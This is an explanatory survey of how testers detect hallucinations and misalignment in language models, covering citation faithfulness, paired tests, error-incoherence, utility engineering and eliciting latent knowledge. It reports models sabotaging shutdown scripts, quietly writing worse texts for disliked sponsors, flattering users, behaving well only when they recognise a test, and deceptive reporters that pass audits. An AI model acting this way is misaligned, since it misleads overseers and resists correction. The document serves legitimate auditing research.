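When a model summarises a document or answers questions from one, a tester can compare the text with the document. Entailment-based metrics split the text into statements and use an entailment model to predict whether the document implies each one. They can find an error that the writing model repeats in every sample, because the document is a source outside that model.

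Comparing sampled answers does poorly on this task. In *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy had AUROC scores of 0.52 to 0.56 on summaries and 0.51 to 0.61 on answers written from retrieved documents. Two good summaries may include different facts, which looks like disagreement, and a model may misread the document the same way in every sample. The best activation probe for each model reached 0.70 to 0.84 on answers from retrieved documents, but no detector exceeded 0.70 on summaries.

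*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes two common scores for answers with citations. Precision is the share of citations whose document supports the statement, and recall is the share of all statements that have a supporting citation. If an answer makes four statements, cites one document for each of three of them, and two of those documents support their statements, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1/2.

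Unimportant citations can inflate precision. One user asked how long a character in *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which added nothing to the question, but none to "three months", the fact the user wanted. All five could be correct without helping the user check the answer.

If a document is wrong, a faithful summary repeats its errors. Even when the document is right, a statement that follows logically from it can mislead. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example of a verified fact that tariffs for France will go up 10 percent. The claim that tariffs "for either France or some other European countries" will go up 10 percent follows logically, so a logic-based checker accepts it. But readers will infer that other countries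 may face higher tariffs, and there is no evidence for that.

Chan and colleagues propose that a language model list what readers would infer from a claim, so that the checker can test those inferences too. They acknowledge that the list may contain invented or irrelevant items, and they argue for the proposal without testing it experimentally. They also warn that rewarding strict logical consistency during training could weaken a model's ability to predict how people will read a sentence.

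### Citations and quotations valid by construction

A developer can make it impossible for a model to invent sources or change the wording of quotations. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. If the software numbers the passages 1 to 5, constrained decoding can allow only those numbers as citations. To quote a passage, the model can select where the quotation starts and ends, and ordinary software can copy the words between those points.

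Neither guarantee covers meaning. If a report contains the words "it would be a mistake to conclude that the drug is safe", then "the drug is safe" is an exact quotation, even though the full sentence rejects that conclusion.

Even a citation that supports its claim may not have informed the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. A model may produce an answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that seems to fit, which they call post-rationalisation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that such citations give a misleading impression of credibility.

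To test for this, Wallat and colleagues recorded an answer from Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG, then copied a few words from a cited statement into another passage and asked the question again. If the model then cited the altered passage, that suggests it was matching words rather than citing the source of its answer. The model cited the altered passage in 57 percent of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12 percent when it was random.

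In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

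This happened for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set answered from web pages. All of these citations pointed to real passages in the required format, so a format check would have passed them all.

The control matters most for a third version of the test, which alters a passage that the answer already cited for another statement. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because they had been cited, so the citation rate without the added words was 100 percent. With the added words, the model cited them 79 to 90 percent of the time, but given that baseline, the high rate does not show severe post-rationalisation. The corresponding 55 percent in the earlier study is therefore hard to interpret.

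The 57 percent figure doesn't have this problem, but it covers only cases in which the original statement reappeared, about two thirds of the total. Command R+ also writes an answer without citations before producing one with them, which may encourage post-rationalisation. Both studies measure how easily a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. They don't directly measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, since ordinary passages don't contain planted words.

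Rewarding correct final answers does not stop models from following the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Given the same passages, the agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model did. The experiment would probably have detected a difference of 7 percentage points or more.

An entailment check would probably catch the citation to the television episode, because that passage does not say who played the Joker in the film. It would not catch a citation to a passage that supports the answer when the model produced that answer from memory. This may not matter to someone who only wants to verify the answer, but it should matter to someone who relies on the system to follow its documents, because the model may give the same answer after the documents change. A tester can check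 for this by altering the relevant fact in the passage and seeing whether the answer changes.

Restricting which passages a model can cite can also hide unsupported claims. Wallat and colleagues note that invented references are relatively easy to spot. But if a model has no source for a claim and the format requires it to cite one of five real passages, the reader gets a working citation that doesn't support the claim. Developers can reduce this risk by permitting "no source", just as a schema should permit "unknown".

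### Which errors each method catches

| Method | Removes | Exposes | Leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring spread across samples | Nothing | Wrong answers that vary | Wrong answers that every sample repeats |
| Majority voting | Wrong answers that lose the vote | Nothing, unless the developer keeps the counts | Wrong answers that win |
| Checking with a second model | Nothing | Errors that the models do not share | Shared misconceptions |
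| Negated, joined and reversed questions | Nothing | Answers that conflict across questions | False answers that fit together |
| Entailment from a source | Nothing | Statements the source does not support | Errors in the source and misleading implications |
| Restricted citations and copied quotations | Invented sources and misquotations | Nothing | Real passages that do not support or did not inform the answer |

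The methods work best on different errors, so combining them helps. Some errors still pass every check. If a widely copied article gives the wrong date for a battle, a model trained on it may repeat that date in every sample, reject the negation of the claim, agree with a second model and quote the article exactly. Finding the error requires an independent source.

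## Comparing behaviour across situations to find misalignment

A model's actions can be inconsistent, as can its statements. It may praise an essay when the user claims to have written it and criticise the same essay when the user doesn't, or follow a safety rule only when the prompt looks like a test. Each response can seem reasonable on its own, so testers compare responses to find these inconsistencies. But comparison can't detect a model that behaves badly in the same way everywhere, and researchers disagree about whether to expect consistent or inconsistent failures from more capable models.

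### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester gives a model the same task in two versions that differ only in a cue that should not matter, then compares how often some behaviour occurs:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{task with cue})-P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{task without cue}).$$

The tester runs each version several times, because random sampling alone makes the two rates differ. The test needs no answer key, but someone has to judge that the cue is irrelevant, and that judgement can be wrong. If the user is a doctor, their opinion about a diagnosis is evidence, so a model that gives it some weight is not necessarily sycophantic.

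Tests for sycophancy use the user's stated view as the cue. Pres and colleagues describe two such tests. One checks whether feedback becomes more positive when the user says they like the work, and the other checks whether factual answers move towards what the user believes. Later versions test whether a model endorses the user's moral choices or accepts a slanted description of a problem. Sycophancy also occurs in widely used products, and OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o after its flattery frustrated users.

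A paired test with a hint as the cue can also check whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. Suppose a model picks option C on 10 of 100 questions, and on 60 of the same questions after the tester adds a note suggesting C. Ignoring random variation, the note changed at least 50 answers. If the reasoning mentions the note in 15 of the 60 cases, at least 35 answers changed because of the note without the reasoning mentioning it.

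Pres and colleagues also describe the reverse test, which changes the factor that the model gave as decisive. If a model writes that it rejected a loan because the applicant's income was too low, the tester raises the income and asks again. If the model still rejects the loan, its explanation was probably wrong or incomplete.

When the cue is a sign of being tested, the comparison can understate the difference in behaviour, because the ordinary-looking prompts are also tests and the model may recognise them. The other versions don't have this weakness. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 percent of runs when it recognises a test and in 12 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the ordinary-looking prompts as tests, it breaks the rule in 7 percent of them, and the tester measures a difference of 5 points instead of 10. If it recognises all of them, the tester measures no difference.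 A small difference is therefore reassuring only if the tester has separate evidence that the model took the ordinary-looking prompts for real use.

### When a paired test changes the diagnosis

Paired tests can also show that alarming behaviour has an innocent cause. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave reasoning models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then changed the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and most of the resistance disappeared. The original prompt had contained two conflicting instructions with no order of priority, and the models apparently resolved the conflict differently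 from run to run.

Other paired tests find changes that nobody would notice in a single response. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. In one comparison, half of the prompts added that a sponsor would fund a harmful cause if the model's text won. Three AI judges compared each pair of texts in both orders without seeing the sponsor's promise. If the promise had made no difference, the texts written with it should have won half of the decided comparisons. They won 40.5 percent overall and only 29.9 percent for grant abstracts.

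Zhou and Ackerman had already removed outright refusals, so in these cases the models did the work but did it worse. The other half of the prompts named no sponsor, so the two halves differed in more than the harmfulness of the cause. Still, a model's texts were no better when the prompt promised to fund a cause that matched its preferences than when it named no cause, so the mere presence of a sponsor is less likely to explain the drop. Whether the drop counts as misalignment depends on what developers intend. Many would probably accept an open refusal but not quietly worse work, since a user can't respond to an objection that the model never states.

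### Consistent and erratic errors

When a model misbehaves, it may do the same wrong thing on every run or something different each time. Hägele and colleagues, in research from an Anthropic fellowship programme, separate the two by splitting error into bias and variance. Bias measures how far the model's average response is from the target, and variance measures how much individual responses differ from that average:

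$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_q\text{variance}(q)}{\sum_q\text{error}(q)},$$

where the sums run over the questions $q$ in a test.

Suppose a question has four options, of which A is right. We can write each response as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and measure distances as sums of squared differences.

| Responses over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
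|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Each option a quarter of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the last row, the average response is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). It differs from the target (1, 0, 0, 0) by 0.1 in two places, which gives a squared bias of 0.02. The total error is 0.2, so variance accounts for the other 0.18.

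The last row also shows a limit of the measure, which counts rare misbehaviour as erratic even when a stable aim produces it. If a model makes only one kind of mistake on a question, with probability $e$, its error-incoherence on that question is $1-e$. An agent that sabotages one run in 100, always in the same way and for the same reason, would score 99 percent. The paper's main analysis uses KL divergence instead of squared differences, but the paper reports similar results with both.

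### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), the broader MMLU test, real software repairs, and questionnaires about risky attitudes such as a desire to survive. For the software repairs, they calculated error from which automated tests each repair passed.

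Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning on every task. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also split the runs for each question at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Setting a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models, perhaps because it gave them more chances to correct mistakes.

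Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

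Averaging $E$ responses from o4-mini made variance fall in proportion to $1/E$ but did not change bias. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts this way, because it can't undo some actions, such as deleting a file, and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified goals. If training rewards the wrong thing, more capable models should learn to pursue it more reliably, and bias would dominate. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

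### Critics of the "hot mess" account

Several critics accept the link with reasoning length but reject the conclusions about future AI. In the blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a high score doesn't show how much harm a model could do. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias scores close to 100 percent although it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

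RobertM also argues that bias in these tests mostly reflects a lack of ability. A small network that stops short of the lowest point isn't aiming for a different one, and a model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry, not a hidden aim. RobertM also points out that larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family made more consistent errors than smaller ones on four of five groups of questions. Replying to the post, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead.

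*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result on reasoning length. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can support any of them. Longer runs would then spread over more answers because of the questions, regardless of the model. Splitting the runs for each question doesn't rule this out.

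A single number may also combine faults that need different remedies. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of an instruction over a long task, one that never looks for information it needs, and one whose values are wrong. To tell them apart, the post proposes repeating the instruction just before the harmful step and, if the harm continues, giving the agent a tool for requesting more information. Faults that remain after both changes are the best candidates for wrong values. The author predicts that lost instructions cause most of the inconsistency, but has not run the test.

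The results are therefore better evidence about how reliably models perform long tasks than about whether they have hidden aims. The experiments did not include a model that schemes only when it sees an opportunity. Such a model could appear erratic, as the agent that sabotages one run in 100 does.

### Separating incoherence from ambiguity and indifference

Even a coherent model can vary its responses, because a question has two reasonable readings or the model has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues argue that much research on coherence ignores these causes. They reanalysed the data of Hägele and colleagues and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend with model size.

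For their own test, they wrote 175 short, clear questions that either involved high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 grouped the responses so that no single agent could sincerely hold positions from different groups. The score is the entropy of the group sizes, as in semantic entropy. If a model answers "I don't know" every time, all its responses fall into one group and it scores zero.

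The Claude and OpenAI models scored 0.06 nats on average. A model would get about the same score if, on 30 percent of the questions, one response in 20 disagreed with the rest, and on the other questions all the responses agreed. The test deliberately counts only glaring contradictions, so a low score does not prove that a model is coherent.

The researchers also tested model organisms they had fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 with published recipes. These models scored 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the original GPT-4.1 always gave compatible answers, while a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another model organism, trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, often answered "Who are you?" as Hitler. But it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?", which suggests that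 training had taught the model to associate the name with questions about identity in general instead of giving it a stable persona.

Earlier research found that the insecure-code model could report its own misalignment when asked for a rating from 0 to 100. Its answers to open questions about itself varied between runs. One answer described an ability to generate malware, and another described its purpose as writing romance. A single self-report from such a model is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour.

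These model organisms are easy to find with an incoherence audit, but a more carefully trained model might not be. When the researchers mixed harmless data into the training of two models with a political slant on economics, coherence returned to the original model's level. If the slant survived, the audit would have missed it. Two of the most incoherent organisms also lost 16 and 20 points on a school mathematics test, so general damage may explain some of their contradictions. An audit's success on crude model organisms may therefore lead us to overestimate how well it would detect coherent misalignment.

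### Reading values from consistent choices

Consistency can also help reveal misalignment. If a model's choices fit a single ranking, a tester can compute the ranking and examine it for values that no individual answer would show. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot".

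They showed a model two events at a time and required it to reply only "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. They repeated each question with the order reversed and combined the results into a probability that the model prefers one event to the other. They then gave each event an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, chosen so that the following formula fits the choices between any two events A and B:

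$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\Phi(d/s),\qquad d=\mu_A-\mu_B,\qquad s^2=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2.$$

The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two events differ by 1 in average utility and their variances sum to 1, the model should prefer the better one about 84 percent of the time.

This formula fits well only if the choices are close to a single ranking, and the fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected if each choice were a coin flip.

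To compare values, Mazeika and colleagues varied quantities, such as the number of lives saved in a country, and fitted the curve $U(N)=a\ln N+b$ for each country. If two countries have $a=1$ and their values of $b$ differ by 2.3, one life in the higher-ranked country has the same utility as $e^{2.3}$, or about ten, lives in the lower-ranked one. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

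The trends were mixed. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, but they were also less willing to have their own values changed later.

If GPT-4o had chosen inconsistently, the formula would have fitted badly and the exchange rate would have meant little. Because its choices were coherent, thousands of unremarkable ones together provided evidence of a possible fault. The model would have scored well on a test for contradictions alone.

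### Preferences that change with the question

The main objection is that a forced choice can create the preference it measures. A model with no preference between lives in two countries still has to answer "A" or "B", so a weak association with a country's name may determine its answer. If the association is stable, the choices will fit a ranking. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that measurements of models' cultural values are very sensitive to the method. According to Graham and colleagues, when Khan's team added a neutral option to comparisons of lives in different countries, GPT-4o chose it every time.

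That result could mean that GPT-4o was indifferent and the forced choice produced a false alarm. It could also mean that training taught the model to choose neutral answers to sensitive questions, in which case the neutral option hides a bias that would reappear when the model has to choose. A better test would give the model a realistic task with limited resources, such as ranking requests for aid, and change only the nationality of the people who need help.

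A model's rankings can also be free of cycles and still depend on wording. Suppose a model ranks three events A, B, C with one wording and C, B, A with another. Neither ranking contains a cycle, but every preference has reversed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which studies economic choices, treats indifference to irrelevant features of a question separately from the absence of cycles. The models it tested rarely produced cycles and behaved in many ways like textbook rational agents.

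Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* cites Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes of wording and context, and weak ones, which are averages over many trials and can flip under other conditions. Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options, so a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent instead of biased towards the first position. Averaging over wordings can likewise make a weak preference look like a mild but stable one. Testers can avoid this by reporting the ranking for each wording separately.

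Other studies find several kinds of instability. Graham and colleagues cite research by Ajayi and others in which models that chose A over B often failed to choose an improved version of A over B. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. This doesn't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, because the models were estimating someone else's preferences and had to give amounts, which are harder to keep consistent than choices between two options.

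### Do measured preferences guide behaviour?

Even a stable preference may have no effect outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by fitting utilities to their seven models' choices, using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of new choices correctly, so these preferences were coherent by the usual standard. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won the competition. In one prompt the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. They used the same tasks and judges to test the effect of plain instructions:

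| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate of the version expected to do better | Clear effects, of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% | 0 |
| An added plea to do well, or none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or "a skilled" one | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could produce better texts and the judges could recognise them, so a lack of either ability doesn't explain why the preferred outcomes had so little effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 percent, which is consistent with only a small effect.

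This is good evidence that the ranking does not act as an incentive for writing well. It is weaker evidence about decisions where the model chooses between the ranked outcomes themselves. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and others, which found that models' donation advice and refusals were in line with their preferences, but that those preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. An objectionable exchange rate is therefore a reason to test a model before letting it allocate aid, but it does not show that the model pursues that exchange rate in other work.

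### Bad behaviour that never varies

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the situations that allow it. What a paired test shows depends on when it does so:

| Model | Obvious tests | Ordinary-looking tests | Real use | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always behaves well | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Misbehaves unless a test is obvious | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20 points |
| Misbehaves unless it recognises a test, and recognises all of them | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0 points |
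| Misbehaves everywhere | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

Three of these models would get the same result if testers reported only the difference. Reporting the rates too exposes the model that misbehaves everywhere, provided testers can recognise the misbehaviour. The model that detects every test scores perfectly on both measures, so finding it requires evidence from real use or from inside the model.

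Misbehaviour that testers can't recognise is even harder to find. Like a factual error that a model repeats in every sample, it leaves no disagreement to measure and no visibly wrong answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analyse such a case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it could not forecast the false picture.

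The developers therefore add a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
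- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe, that nobody touched the camera, and that the robber left with nothing. If the simulated person reasons coherently, these false answers are consistent with each other and will pass any audit of a single situation.

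### The cost of a consistent false story

Comparing situations can still expose the human simulator. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, and in one of two versions of the video the screen later tears. The tear comes after the theft, so it can't affect whether the diamond was stolen, but the human simulator reports a theft only when a viewer can see the tear. This is a paired test in which the irrelevant cue is whether people could notice the crime. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising reporters for inconsistencies between situations.

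They hope such checks will make a false story computationally demanding to maintain. A reporter that translates directly only has to look up what the predictor represents, while one that tells a false story has to fit its answer to any of an enormous number of other situations that testers might choose to compare. If honesty takes less computation, training that favours quick answers may produce an honest reporter.

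Christiano and colleagues then argue against their own proposal. Penalising inconsistency might instead produce a reporter that gives whatever answers look consistent to human checkers. They suspect that some false story always passes the consistency checks, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. In practice, people also use other standards, such as simplicity, to choose between consistent stories.

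The outcome then depends on which reporter needs more computation. The computation needed to satisfy human checkers depends mainly on how people understand the world, so it need not grow as the predictor becomes more complicated. Direct translation may become harder, because the reporter has to find "the diamond" among increasingly unfamiliar concepts. For a sufficiently complicated predictor, deception could therefore need less computation than honesty. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

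Their method is to look for any conceivable case where a proposal fails, so it doesn't estimate how likely the failure is. The experiments described above don't settle the question either, because none trained a reporter against varied checks and then compared its answers with facts the checkers could not see. Such an experiment would need a setting where the researchers know the truth but withhold it from the people or models doing the checking.
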